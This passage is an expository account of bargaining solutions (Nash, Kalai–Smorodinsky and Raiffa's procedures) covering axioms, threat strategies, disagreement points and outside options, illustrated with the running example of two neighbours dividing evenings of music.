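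Luke and Matthew can run into the same problem. Suppose Luke owns a trumpet mute and will lend it only as part of an agreement, so the disagreement point stays at the security levels, (3.25, 2.80). With the mute, both men can play at once and Luke hears only the piano. This arrangement is worth 7 to Luke, as much as playing alone, and 5 to Matthew, who would get only 3 from listening. Their best payoffs are still 7 for Luke and 10 for Matthew. But Nash's scheme now gives Matthew 7.03 instead of 7.28, so he has a reason to lose the mute.

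### The Kalai–Smorodinsky scheme

Write b₁ and b₂ for the parties' best payoffs. The Kalai–Smorodinsky scheme draws a straight line from the disagreement point (d₁, d₂) to the point (b₁, b₂) and picks the last available point on it. Each party then gets the same fraction of its best possible gain:

(F₁ − d₁) ÷ (b₁ − d₁) = (F₂ − d₂) ÷ (b₂ − d₂).

In the example above, each party's best payoff is 1 in both regions, so the award lies on the 45-degree line. It rises from (0.75, 0.75) to about (0.77, 0.77), so both parties gain from the new outcomes.

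Luke's best possible gain is 7 − 3.25 = 3.75 and Matthew's is 10 − 2.80 = 7.2. If Luke plays on a share t of the nights, the fractions are equal when

(0.75 + 3t) ÷ 3.75 = (7.2 − 7t) ÷ 7.2,

which gives t of about 0.451. The payoffs are (5.35, 6.84), and each man gets 56% of his best possible gain. If Luke lends the mute, the award becomes (5.61, 7.32), which is better for both.

Kalai and Smorodinsky proved that their scheme is the only one that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and individual monotonicity. To check that it satisfies them, we can rescale the utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and both best payoffs are 1. The award is then (k, k) for some number k.

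- **Efficiency:** If k is 1, both parties have their best payoff. If k is smaller, suppose that some available point gave party 1 more than k and party 2 exactly k. Mixing in a small chance of party 2's best outcome would lift party 2 above k and still leave party 1 above k, so (k, k) would not be the last available point on the line. The same argument works with the parties exchanged.
- **Symmetry:** In a symmetric dispute the two best payoffs are equal, so the line runs at 45 degrees.
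- **Scale invariance:** A fraction of a gain does not depend on the zero or the unit of the scale.
- **Individual monotonicity:** Suppose that new outcomes leave party 1's best payoff unchanged. Party 2's best payoff is the same or higher, so the line is at least as steep as before. If party 2's award fell, party 1's would have to fall too. But the old award is still available and would be better for both, which efficiency rules out.

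Next, take any scheme that satisfies the four axioms. Kıbrıs gives the argument for two parties.

1. Rescale the dispute as above. For Luke and Matthew, k is 0.56.
2. Draw the smaller region with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (k, k) and (0, 1). All four points are available and the real region is convex, so the smaller region lies inside it.
3. The smaller region is symmetric, so symmetry and efficiency put its award at (k, k).
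4. Enlarge it to the real region. Both best payoffs stay at 1, so by monotonicity neither party can get less than k.
5. Since (k, k) is efficient in the real region, no other available point gives both parties at least k. The award is therefore (k, k).

The proof from monotonicity starts with a region that is too small and adds to it, whereas Nash's starts with one that is too large and cuts it down. Luke and Matthew therefore never have to judge a division they could not carry out. This answers the main complaint about Nash's argument, but the proof relies on the two players' best payoffs.

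Step 4 uses monotonicity only where neither party's best payoff changes. Kıbrıs credits Roth with observing that the theorem therefore holds under restricted monotonicity, a weaker axiom that covers only such cases. Nash's scheme fails even this axiom, since both parties' best payoffs stay at 1 in the example.

*An Impossibility Result* notes that Crott had already proposed the Kalai–Smorodinsky scheme on the basis of experimental results, and that Butrim attributed it to the Russian game theorist Germeier. Kıbrıs cites a 1984 game by Hervé Moulin whose equilibrium is the Kalai–Smorodinsky award, so Nash's scheme is not the only one supported by a model of negotiation.

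The choice between the two schemes matters less than the dispute over them suggests, because both give each party at least half of its best possible gain. The Kalai–Smorodinsky scheme gives both parties the same fraction k of their best gains. If each best gain is scaled to 1, k can't be below ½, since the midpoint between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is always available. Under Nash's scheme, when the scales are chosen so that both parties gain 1, no available pair of gains adds up to more than 2, so neither party could have gained more than twice what it got. For Luke and Matthew, the two awards differ by about 23 nights a year.

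### Two limits of the theorem

The efficiency argument requires that the parties can use lotteries or divide something like a calendar. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, describes a region in which payoffs run from 0 to 1 and at least one party must stay at or below some level x. If x is 0.6 and the parties cannot use lotteries, the usual extension of the Kalai–Smorodinsky scheme awards (0.6, 0.6), although (1, 0.6) is feasible and would give party 1 more and party 2 the same. Nash's scheme, extended in the same way, selects both (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1). Both are efficient, but the arbiter must choose between them.

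With three parties, the award can be inefficient even when lotteries are allowed. *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) gives an example in which disagreement gives (0, 0, 0) and the other possible outcomes are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Each party can get at most 1, but parties 2 and 3 can never both gain from the same outcome. The largest fraction of that maximum that all three can get is therefore ½, and the award is (½, ½, ½). A coin toss between the last two outcomes would give (1, ½, ½), which is better for party 1 and no worse for the others. Goel and Krishnaswamy report that for three or more parties no scheme combines efficiency and symmetry with monotonicity. Nash's scheme extends to any number of parties and stays efficient, which is a reason to prefer it if a landlord might join the dispute between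 the flats.

### Raiffa's steps

Raiffa used best payoffs more than twenty years before Kalai and Smorodinsky, but in a procedure rather than an axiom. At each step, each party names the outcome that gives it the most while the other keeps its current payoff, and the parties then move to the average of the two outcomes.

Luke and Matthew reach the efficient line in two steps, passing through (5.125, 6.40), with t at about 0.445. In a region with a curved boundary the steps might never end, but each step at least halves the most that each party can still gain, so the positions converge to a single point.

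Raiffa also suggested a continuous version, in which the position moves gradually towards the average of the two demands instead of jumping there, and changes direction as the demands change. Luke and Matthew start at (3.25, 2.80), and at first Matthew gains 1.92 units for each unit Luke gains. While Luke's payoff is below 4, Matthew can demand 10, but Luke's best demand shrinks once Matthew's payoff passes 3. The path therefore bends upwards until about (4, 4.36), then runs straight, with Matthew gaining 7/3 units for each unit Luke gains. It reaches the efficient line at (5.21, 7.18), where t is about 0.403.

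The last stretch of the path shows the link with Nash's scheme. Along the efficient line, Matthew loses 7/3 units for each unit Luke gains, so the path rises at the same rate as the line falls. Luce and Raiffa pointed out that the continuous path always meets the boundary this way, and that a straight path that does so ends at the Nash solution. Luke and Matthew would reach Nash's award if Matthew gained 7/3 units for each unit Luke gained from the start.

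| Scheme | Luke's share of nights | Luke's fraction of his best gain | Matthew's fraction of his best gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 38.9% | 51% | 62% |
| Raiffa, continuous | 40.3% | 52% | 61% |
| Raiffa, step by step | 44.5% | 56% | 57% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 45.1% | 56% | 56% |

The step-by-step scheme comes so close to the Kalai–Smorodinsky award here that the two are easy to confuse, and several writers have confused them. Trockel (2009), in *An Axiomatization of the Sequential Raiffa Solution*, reports that Martin Shubik's 1984 textbook described the two schemes as essentially the same and then worked an example with Raiffa's steps, although the schemes give different awards in that example. Trockel blames Raiffa's 1953 article, which discussed four schemes opaquely. One was a variant of the Kalai–Smorodinsky scheme that uses each party's best payoff anywhere in the region, even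 where the other party would do worse than with no agreement. This variant coincides with the Kalai–Smorodinsky scheme in the dispute that Raiffa drew. It also does so for Luke and Matthew, because each man's solo leaves the other above his security level.

### Axioms for the steps

Trockel found an axiom that closely fits Raiffa's procedure. In some disputes the efficient boundary is a straight line, each end of which leaves one party with its disagreement payoff. Rescaling makes such a dispute symmetric, so efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance together require the award to be the midpoint of the line. In any other dispute, the arbiter can draw the largest such triangle that fits inside the region of feasible payoffs, with one corner at the disagreement point. Trockel's axiom requires the final award to stay the same if the parties first move to the midpoint of the side opposite that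 corner and treat it as the new disagreement point.

The proof that only Raiffa's steps satisfy the four axioms is short. By Trockel's axiom, the award does not change when the disagreement point moves to the first midpoint or, by the same reasoning, to each later one. The award must always lie in the set of outcomes that would still benefit both parties. This set shrinks towards a single point as the disagreement point moves, so the award is that point.

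Trockel proved a matching result for Nash's scheme. It remains the only scheme that satisfies the axioms when independence is weakened to apply only where the larger region is a triangle with a straight efficient edge. On this account the two schemes share three axioms, but Nash's uses one triangle drawn around the region and Raiffa's uses a series of triangles drawn inside it. Trockel concluded that Raiffa's steps need no idea of fairness beyond the three shared axioms, applied repeatedly.

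Trockel wrote in 2009 that nobody had yet found axioms for the step-by-step scheme, but later corrected this in *Robustness of Intermediate Agreements for the Discrete Raiffa Solution*, crediting Salonen with the first set, in 1988. The article also gives a counterexample to a proposition in Anbarci and Sun's *Robustness of intermediate agreements and bargaining solutions* and repairs the proposition with an axiom similar to Salonen's. Anbarci and Sun had started from the observation that parties settle most real disputes gradually, with each interim agreement becoming the disagreement point for the next round. They looked for conditions under which interim agreements do not change the final award, and used them to characterise Nash's scheme as well as Raiffa's.

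### When to prefer each axiom

If the parties are likely to settle in stages, an arbiter has a reason to choose Nash's scheme. *Characterizing the Nash and Raiffa bargaining solutions by disagreement point axioms* (1991) derives it without the independence axiom. Its main axiom requires the award to stay the same when the disagreement point moves part of the way towards it. Suppose Luke and Matthew sign an interim agreement halfway between their security levels and the final award, and then ask the arbiter to settle the rest. Under Nash's scheme, Luke still ends with 38.9% of the nights. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky scheme, his share falls from 45.1% to 42.0%, so he would do better to refuse the interim agreement.

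Independence also suits an arbiter who can't be sure of the most each party could get. Nash's award depends only on the disagreement point and on the exchange rate between the parties' payoffs near the award. The Kalai–Smorodinsky award depends on each party's best possible outcome, and neither of these will ever happen. In a wage dispute, nobody may have any idea how much the employer could pay before preferring a strike. If the outcomes removed from the game were never serious possibilities, it seems right that removing them should not change the award.

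The case for monotonicity is strongest when the parties will live with the award while their opportunities change. The arbiter then does not want either party to profit from blocking an improvement, as Matthew would with the mute. The Kalai–Smorodinsky scheme does not fully prevent this. In the dispute over $10 and $100, it gives ($6.67, $33.33) under the $50 limit and ($5, $50) without it, so party 1 has a reason to defend the limit. Individual monotonicity permits this because lifting the limit raises party 2's best payoff. Preventing every such loss requires strong monotonicity, but no efficient and symmetric scheme is both strongly monotonic and scale invariant.

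*Fairness in Bargaining and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution* (Rachmilevitch, 2011) gives another reason to prefer the scheme. People who argue about fairness tend to compare either their gains ("if you gain this much, I should too") or how far each falls short of what they had hoped for. Rachmilevitch requires that each party get at least the smaller of its payoffs under equal gains and under equal losses. For Luke and Matthew, equal gains would give Luke 64.5% of the nights and equal losses 30%, so any award between the two passes, including Nash's. But in Kalai and Smorodinsky's example, both standards give the parties 0.77 each, so Nash's award of (1, 0.7) fails. The Kalai-Smorodinsky scheme is the only scale-invariant one for two parties that always passes, because rescaling any dispute so that both best gains equal 1 makes the two standards give the same award, and no other award then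 passes.

Neither axiom helps the poor person much when he must divide $100 with a rich and selfish one. Nash's scheme gives the poor person $25. The Kalai–Smorodinsky scheme gives about $26, because at $25 the two people already get nearly equal fractions of their best gains, 0.73 for the poor person and 0.75 for the rich one. According to Kıbrıs, under both schemes a party does better when the other becomes more averse to risk. In the tariff talks between the European Union and a candidate country, a cautious candidate, whose utility is the square root of the tariff, gets a tariff of 0.33 under Nash's scheme and 0.38 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky scheme. A risk-neutral candidate gets 0.5 under either.

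The two camps are close in one respect. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky scheme, removing outcomes does not change the award as long as the award itself and both best payoffs remain. Peitler therefore adopts a weak form of independence that both schemes satisfy, and objects instead to how they treat two people who claim one indivisible object. Under both schemes, the arbiter tosses a coin. An arbiter who obeyed the usual axioms for choice under risk would value the toss at the average of its two outcomes, and so could never strictly prefer it to both. Peitler keeps those axioms and derives a scheme that maximises the sum of the two players' gains, each measured as a fraction of that player's best possible gain. For Luke and Matthew the sum is 1.20 if Matthew plays every night and 1.03 if Luke does, so Matthew would play every night.

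That award is efficient and scale-invariant, but Luke would hardly call it fair. Peitler replies that fairness means giving both parties equal consideration, not equal expected results, and that much of a coin toss's appeal has other sources, such as the comfort of losing in public by chance instead of by decision. Commercial arbitrators seem to act on this view. Peitler quotes the American Arbitration Association as saying that its arbitrators decide clearly for one party in over 94.5% of cases. However, those cases are mostly about who is right, and neither Luke nor Matthew is in the wrong.

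## Setting the disagreement point

Nearly every award computed for Luke and Matthew so far has started from their security levels, (3.25, 2.80). An arbiter who measures gains from a different point will reach a different award, and the choice of starting point can matter more than the choice of scheme.

| Disagreement point | Payoffs | Luke's nights: Nash | Raiffa's steps | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
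| Security levels | (3.25, 2.80) | 38.9% | 44.5% | 45.1% |
| Mixed equilibrium | (3.25, 2.80) | 38.9% | 44.5% | 45.1% |
| Luke's solo | (7, 3) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Matthew's solo | (4, 10) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both play every night | (1, 2) | 7.1% | 28.6% | 36.4% |

Under Nash's scheme, Luke's share falls from 142 nights a year to 26 if the arbiter moves the disagreement point from the security levels to the payoffs when both men play. No switch of scheme at the security levels changes his share nearly as much.

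### Security levels

Every finite game has exactly one pair of security levels, and an award based on them never leaves a party worse off than it could have been on its own. Luce and Raiffa called using them as the disagreement point the Shapley procedure, because it slightly generalizes a special case of the value that Lloyd Shapley defined for games with many players. In that special case, the parties can pay each other, and each gets the average of the payoff it can secure alone and the payoff it adds to the total by joining the other. If Luke and Matthew's payoffs were in dollars, Luke could secure 3.25 alone and would add 14 − 2.80 = 11.20 by joining Matthew, so he would get 7.225.

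Luce and Raiffa then gave a game that casts doubt on the procedure.

| | Player 2 chooses left | Player 2 chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses top | (1, 4) | (−1, −4) |
| Player 1 chooses bottom | (−4, −1) | (4, 1) |

Player 1 can guarantee an expected payoff of 0 by choosing top with probability 4/5, and player 2 can do the same by tossing a fair coin. With (0, 0) as the disagreement point, symmetry and efficiency give the award (2.5, 2.5), because the payoff region is symmetric about the 45-degree line through that point. The game's mixed equilibrium also gives payoffs of (0, 0), so using it as the disagreement point leads to the same award.

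The game is asymmetric even though the region is symmetric. If player 2 threatens to choose left, player 1 can give in by choosing top, which gives payoffs of (1, 4), or threaten to choose bottom, which would give (−4, −1). The efficient outcomes add up to 5, so the product of the gains over (−4, −1) is (x + 4)(6 − x), where x is player 1's payoff. This product is largest at x = 1, so the award is again (1, 4). Either way, player 2 gets 4, the highest payoff in the table.

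Player 1 has no such threat. If player 2 threatened to choose right, the award would be (4, 1) whether player 1 chose top or bottom. Player 2's choice alone decides who does well, and the security levels do not reflect this. Luce and Raiffa used the example to argue against basing bargaining on security levels.

### An equilibrium

An equilibrium is a more plausible prediction of what will happen if the talks fail, but the arbiter may have to choose among several. In Luce and Raiffa's game, (1, 4) and (4, 1) are both equilibrium payoffs, and an arbiter who started from either would have to settle on that same outcome. The same is true of Luke's solo and Matthew's solo.

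The mixed equilibrium leaves something to divide, but in both games it leads to the same award as the security levels, so it does not reflect player 2's advantage either.

### Threats

A threat is a strategy that a party commits itself to play if there is no agreement. The negotiation model that Nash published in 1953 has four steps:

1. Each party chooses a threat, which may be a mixed strategy, without knowing the other's choice.
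2. Each party learns the other's threat.
3. Each party demands a payoff without knowing the other's demand.
4. If the demands are compatible, both parties get what they asked for. Otherwise both must carry out their threats.

Steps 3 and 4 are the game of simultaneous demands, which leads to the Nash solution, with the payoffs that the two threats would produce as the disagreement point. This leaves only the choice of threats to analyse, and each party chooses its threat to move the disagreement point in its own favour.

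For Luke and Matthew, the product of gains is largest where 7 times Luke's gain equals 3 times Matthew's. If their threats would pay (L, M), this condition gives Luke a share of the nights equal to

t = (7L − 3M + 2) ÷ 42.

Applying the formula to the four outcomes gives Luke's share for each pair of threats.

| | Matthew threatens to play | Matthew threatens silence |
|---|---|---|
| Luke threatens to play | 3/42 | 42/42 |
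| Luke threatens silence | 0 | 13/42 |

Luke wants a large number and Matthew wants a small one. Playing gives Luke a larger number in both columns and Matthew a smaller number in both rows. Mixed threats cannot improve on this because they only average the entries. Both men therefore threaten to play every night, which makes the disagreement point (1, 2). Luke gets 3/42 of the nights, or one in 14, and the resulting payoffs are about (4.21, 9.50).

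Luke does so badly because his threat to play at the same time as Matthew hurts him almost as much as it hurts Matthew. If Matthew plays and Luke plays too instead of listening, Luke loses 3, which counts for 21 in the formula, and Matthew loses 8, which counts for 24. If Luke plays and Matthew plays too, Matthew loses only 1, which counts for 3, while Luke loses 6, which counts for 42.

Braithwaite, whom Luce and Raiffa quote on this point, traced Matthew's advantage to a single difference in taste. Matthew prefers both men playing to silence, and Luke prefers silence. If Luke shared Matthew's taste, so that his payoffs of 1 and 2 were swapped, he would get 24% of the nights instead of 7%.

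The Kalai–Smorodinsky scheme is less sensitive to threats. Under it, both men would still threaten to play, but Luke would get 36% of the nights, because from the disagreement point (1, 2) he could gain at most 6 and Matthew at most 8.

A threat can also benefit the party making it even if carrying it out would hurt both parties. *On the Nash Solution*, by the economist Sechiyama, considers a market with two sellers and no production costs, in which the price is 10 minus twice the total output. Together the sellers can earn at most 12.5. Suppose that without an agreement, seller 1 would produce 1 unit and seller 2 would produce 2. The price would be 4, their profits would be 4 and 8, and the product rule would award them 4.25 and 8.25.

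Suppose seller 1 instead threatens to produce 2.5 units. Carrying out the threat would lower the price to 1, cutting seller 1's own profit from 4 to 2.5 and seller 2's from 8 to 2. The award becomes 6.5 for seller 1 and 6 for seller 2. Seller 2's best reply is also to threaten 2.5 units, which would bring the price to zero and leave both with no profit. The award is then 6.25 each, provided both sellers are prepared to carry out their threats, though neither expects to.

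Raiffa independently arrived at the same scheme as Nash by different reasoning. Luce and Raiffa thought Nash's reasoning was less ad hoc.

### Why optimal threats exist

Luke and Matthew's threats are easy to find because each man has one that is best whatever the other does. In other disputes, each party's best threat may depend on the other's, as in matching pennies, so an arbiter needs to know that some pair of threats are best replies to each other. Sechiyama gives a full proof that such a pair exists, using the way the award depends on the disagreement point.

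For Luke and Matthew, the award depends only on 7L − 3M, so all disagreement points on a line where 7L − 3M is constant give the same award. Each such line rises as steeply as the efficient edge falls, by 7 units of Matthew's payoff for every 3 of Luke's. If the efficient edge is curved, each point on it has its own line, which rises as steeply as the edge falls there. A corner of the edge has a wedge of such lines. The edge gets steeper towards the right, and the lines get steeper with it, so they do not cross inside the region and can be ordered from most favourable to Matthew to most favourable to Luke.

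The rest of the proof resembles Nash's proof that equilibria exist:

1. Hold Matthew's threat fixed. As Luke's threat varies, the disagreement point moves over a convex set, since the payoffs from a mixed threat are the weighted average of the payoffs from the threats in the mixture.
2. Luke's best replies put the disagreement point on the most favourable line that he can reach. If two threats both do this, so does any mixture of them, because the straight segment between two points of a line lies on that line. The same holds for a wedge. Luke's best replies therefore form a convex set.
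3. A small change in the disagreement point changes the award only slightly, so the limit of a sequence of best replies is itself a best reply.
4. The same holds for Matthew. Kakutani's theorem then gives a pair of threats that are best replies to each other.

Luce and Raiffa's game shows why step 2 is about sets. If player 2 threatens left, player 1's threats lead to points on the segment between (1, 4) and (−4, −1). The segment lies on one line, so all of player 1's threats, including mixtures, are equally good replies.

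The proof uses mixed threats, but Tesfatsion (1975), in *Pure Strategy Nash Bargaining Solutions*, observes that people seldom flip coins in wage or trade negotiations. Tesfatsion characterizes disputes in which, for every lottery between two joint actions, a single joint action is at least as good for both parties, so they would not need to randomize. The paper also gives conditions under which optimal threats exist without mixing.

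### Why it does not matter which pair of threats the parties choose

Unlike the original game, the threat game cannot have equilibria with different payoffs. Every award is efficient, so any change of threats that gives Matthew a better award gives Luke a worse one.

Suppose that there were two pairs of optimal threats, a red pair and a blue pair. Start with both men using their red threats.

- If only Luke switches to blue, his award cannot rise, because his red threat is a best reply to Matthew's red one.
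- If Matthew then switches to blue as well, Luke's award cannot rise again, because Matthew's blue threat is a best reply to Luke's blue one and so cannot be worse for Matthew than the red one.

Luke therefore gets at least as much from the red pair as from the blue pair. If we start with both men using blue, we get the reverse inequality, so the two pairs give him the same award. Matthew's award must also be the same, since only one efficient outcome gives Luke that payoff.

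For the same reason, an optimal threat guarantees a player a minimum award. Luke gets at least one night in 14 if he threatens to play, whatever Matthew threatens, and at most one night in 14 if Matthew threatens to play. The scheme thus gives an arbiter a single award for each dispute, which the equilibria of the original game often do not.

### Two more axioms

Nash also derived the scheme from axioms in the same article. Five of the seven adapt his earlier requirements to the wider class of games, and the other two concern strategies:

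- **Fewer strategies:** If one party loses some of its strategies, and everything else stays the same, its award does not rise.
- **Single strategies:** If one party has only a single strategy, one can also reduce the other party to a single strategy in some way that does not raise the first party's award.

The dispute between Luke and Matthew shows how these two axioms lead to the threat scheme. By the first, restricting Luke to his optimal threat does not raise his award. By the second, Matthew can then also be restricted to some single strategy without raising Luke's award. Each man now has one strategy, so there is a single disagreement point, and the earlier axioms require the product rule. Luke's optimal threat guarantees him at least 4.21 under that rule, so his award in the original dispute was at least 4.21. The same argument gives Matthew at least 9.50. Only (4.21, 9.50) satisfies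 both conditions.

Nash admitted that the need for the axiom about single strategies is not immediately obvious. The axiom prevents a party's threats from reinforcing one another, so a large stock of threats is worth no more than the best threat in it.

Nash also pointed out that the axioms do not mention threats or demands, yet lead to the same solution as the negotiation model. He took this as a sign that the solution applies more widely. This puzzled Luce and Raiffa, who could not see how to justify the two new axioms except by imagining a negotiation with threats and demands, much like Nash's. They concluded that neither derivation is convincing alone but the two support each other.

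The axiom about fewer strategies is open to a more direct objection. Suppose Luke owns a player piano that starts at nine every evening and that he cannot stop unless both men sign an agreement. Luke has lost the option of silence, but under Nash's scheme his award stays at one night in 14, which is consistent with the axiom. Matthew, however, would rather listen to the piano, which is worth 3 to him, than play over it, which is worth 2. If the arbiter asks what Matthew would actually do without an agreement, the disagreement point is (7, 3) and Luke gets every night, so losing an option has helped him.

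### Rewarding the power to harm

The philosopher John Rawls discussed the two bachelors in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and held that giving to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice. He changed the example so that Matthew plays the drums, Luke plays the violin, and Matthew does not care whether Luke plays, in which case Matthew may play as often as he likes.

In that version, however, the result does not depend on threats. Matthew can secure his best outcome without any agreement, so he would also play every night if the arbiter started from security levels or from an equilibrium. Rawls's complaint therefore extends beyond Nash's scheme to any scheme that starts from what the parties are able to do, which may differ from what they are entitled to do. Rawls wanted a morally acceptable starting point, and none of the candidates here is meant to be one.

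Basing the disagreement point on threats also creates bad incentives. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* (Diffractor, 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a scheme closely related to Nash's for parties who can pay each other. Each party gets half the total plus half the difference between its disagreement payoff and the other's. A party that acquires a way to do $1,000 of damage to the other, at no cost to itself, can therefore demand $500 more without ever using it. This gives everyone a reason to invent more damaging weapons, and the money spent on them makes nobody better off.

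We can test the three candidates by giving Matthew such a threat. Suppose he could also smash Luke's piano, with payoffs of −20 to Luke and 1 to Matthew.

- **Threats:** Matthew now threatens to smash the piano, and Luke's share falls from one night in 14 to none.
- **Security levels:** Luke can no longer guarantee himself more than −20. His share falls from 38.9% to none here as well.
- **Equilibria:** Smashing the piano is never a best reply for Matthew, because he always prefers playing. The three equilibria stay the same, and so do the awards based on them.

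Security levels do not protect a party from the other's power to harm, although they look more cautious than threats. A party's security level falls whenever the other party gains a new way to do damage, even one the other party would never want to use.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, points out that Nash's solution with threats can give a party less than an equilibrium of the game would. Suppose a shopkeeper earns $100 a day and a neighbour earns nothing. The neighbour can wreck a day's trade, which costs the neighbour $1 and the shopkeeper $200. Because this only loses the neighbour money, the neighbour does not do it in the only equilibrium, and the shopkeeper keeps the full $100. But if the neighbour commits to the threat, the disagreement point is (−1, −100), with the neighbour's payoff first. Splitting the gains equally then gives the neighbour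 $99.50 and the shopkeeper 50 cents. The shopkeeper would do better to refuse arbitration, unless the neighbour would carry out the threat.

The scheme's defenders can answer that the neighbour's power exists whether or not the arbiter takes it into account. As Sechiyama argues, arbitration is useful because it spares the parties a fight by estimating how it would end. If the arbiter misjudges the threats, at least one party will turn the award down. This gives a mediator who cannot impose an award good reason to consider threats, but the reason is weaker for an arbiter whose award binds both parties, since the loser cannot turn it down.

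An arbiter also decides which strategies go into the payoff table. Braithwaite's table includes only playing and silence, and a court would not let Matthew gain bargaining power by threatening to destroy the piano. Excluding unlawful acts removes the worst threats, but it does not help Luke much, because Matthew can legally play his trumpet.

### Falling back on an equilibrium

Diffractor traces the problem to the axiom that extra options never hurt, which amounts to the axiom about fewer strategies. The counterexample is Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver whose car has no steering wheel, through no fault of their own, can expect the other to swerve. If someone then fits a steering wheel, the other driver can demand that they take turns swerving, which leaves the first driver worse off. In Diffractor's view, it can be sensible to pay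 someone who cannot avoid hurting you, but that is no reason to pay someone who could easily avoid it.

Diffractor therefore proposes that the parties' fallback strategies be best replies to each other, so that neither would want to change its strategy if talks broke down. The parties then divide the gains over that fallback outcome. The post recommends correlated equilibria, in which a shared random device tells each party what to do and neither would gain by doing something else. These are easier to compute than Nash equilibria, and any mixture of two of them is also a correlated equilibrium.

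The proposal has a serious problem, which Diffractor acknowledges. A game usually has many correlated equilibria, and the parties have to choose one. The problem is at its worst for Luke and Matthew, because every division of the nights between their solos is a correlated equilibrium. If a lottery decides each evening who plays alone, the other player does best to listen, whatever the odds. Choosing the fallback therefore raises the same dispute as choosing the award.

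Readers of Diffractor's post raised two other objections. One was that a driver in Chicken can adopt a policy of going straight whenever bargaining fails. A driver who really would follow it gets better agreements and seldom has to act on it, so the threat is not absurd. The other was that a fallback based on equilibria gives people a reason to change their preferences before bargaining starts. If Matthew could make himself love the din, he would play regardless of what Luke did, and the only equilibrium would be Matthew playing alone.

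In later work Diffractor proposed the ROSE value, which aims to make awards resistant to threats. Giving one party a button that destroys some of the other's payoff does not change the award. But the scheme also has odd results. If a baker has already baked a loaf and can only give it to one customer or throw it away, the customer should pay one cent for it. To get more, the baker would have to settle the price before baking.

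### Whether the parties would carry out their threats

Nash's model requires a party to carry out its threat if the talks fail. Luke and Matthew would then both have to play every night, although either would do better to stop while the other went on. Unless something bound him to his threat, each man would have a reason to back down, and the other would know it.

Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, first give a stronger justification for Nash's two-stage game by working out his own suggestion for selecting one equilibrium. They then apply similar reasoning to games that the parties repeat without end and in which they can sign contracts at any time. Enforcing threats is much less of a problem in these games than in Nash's single encounter.

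Luke and Matthew's evenings fit the repeated setting. Neither man has to commit to doing something terrible later, because in their deadlock each is already carrying out his threat. If they had been playing over each other for weeks, (1, 2) would be the observed result of having no agreement, and an arbiter could use it without any theory of threats. One reader of Diffractor's post suggested that the disagreement point should reflect what really happens when bargaining breaks down, but noted that nobody observes the conflicts that agreements avoid.

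A party may also lack the money to carry out its optimal threat. Sechiyama gives the example of a union whose strike would hurt the employer more than the workers. By Nash's reasoning the union should threaten to strike, but if its strike fund cannot cover the lost wages, it has to give up. Long negotiations have a similar effect, because each further dollar lost hurts a weak party more than the one before. Sechiyama concludes that the parties may not use their optimal threats, in which case security levels or ordinary competition could be the more realistic starting point.

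This problem comes partly from the payoff table. If the utilities reflected the union's hardship, the strike would already be a poor threat. The arbiter would then need to know how much utility each side would lose in a long strike, and the union has a strong reason to hide how little is left in its fund.

### Outside options

Luke and Matthew cannot move out, so if they fail to agree, they will still spend their evenings in neighbouring flats. In other disputes, a party can leave and deal with someone else. In *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, Vohra and Ray (2025) distinguish the disagreement payoff, which a party gets through inaction (such as nothing in a round that ends without agreement), from an outside option, which it gets by actively leaving (such as another job).

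Suppose a worker and an employer can earn $100 a day together and nothing while they argue, and both value money in proportion to its amount. The worker has an offer from another firm, and the employer has no other worker. If the arbiter treats the offer as the worker's disagreement payoff, the worker gets the offer plus half of what remains of the $100. If the arbiter treats it as an outside option, the worker gets $50 or the offer, whichever is larger.

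| Offer from the other firm | Award if it is a disagreement payoff | Award if it is an outside option |
|---|---|---|
| none | $50 | $50 |
| $30 | $65 | $50 |
| $60 | $80 | $60 |

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton argued for the last column in a 1989 experimental paper, which Vohra and Ray quote. A threat to leave is credible only if leaving pays more than staying. A worker who would get $50 by staying will not leave for a $30 offer from elsewhere, so the employer can ignore it. If the offer is $60, the employer has to match it but need not pay more.

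Vohra and Ray extend this idea to disputes among three or more parties, in which groups can leave together. They derive a version of the product rule from axioms like Nash's and a new one about scaling up payoffs while the groups' options stay the same. The rule still subtracts each party's disagreement payoff, then picks the outcome with the largest product among those that no group would reject in favour of leaving.

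For example, suppose three musicians can earn $120 together and nothing alone, but the pianist and the singer could earn $90 without the drummer. An equal split would give those two $80 between them, so they would leave. The award therefore gives the pianist and the singer $45 each and the drummer $30. If the two could earn only $70 without the drummer, they would have no reason to leave, and each musician would get $40.

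Vohra and Ray use the result to question the idea that bargainers should each first receive what they could get elsewhere and then split the rest. They argue that when parties can pay each other, the rule fits a different ethic, in which the parties get as close to equal payoffs as they can without causing anyone to leave.

The distinction affects what a party benefits from acquiring. If the union paid the worker $20 a day during the dispute, that would be a disagreement payoff, and the award would rise from $50 to $60. An offer of $50 a day from the other firm would not raise the award.

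## Comparing the two parties' gains

An arbiter who accepts scale invariance may not consider which party gains more from an award. Luce and Raiffa doubted that this was always wise. They returned to the dispute in which two people can agree on any point on the line from ($10, $0) to ($0, $100) and get nothing if they fail to agree. The product rule awards ($5, $50). An arbiter who could compare the two people's dollars and wanted both to gain equally would give each about $9.09.

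Suppose the two parties are about equally well off. Party 1 can argue for $9.09 each because refusing ($5, $50) would cost party 1 only $5 but cost party 2 $50. Party 2 can reply that moving from ($5, $50) to equal shares would cost party 2 $40.91 and give party 1 only $4.09 more. Party 1 can then ask why they should measure from ($5, $50), when both have nothing until they agree.

Party 1 can also point to a smaller dispute, where the possible outcomes lie on a line from ($10, $0) to ($0, $10) and the two would surely take $5 each. The larger dispute has far more money in it, yet the product rule still gives party 1 $5. Party 1 does not mind party 2 doing better in the larger dispute, but wants some of the improvement too.

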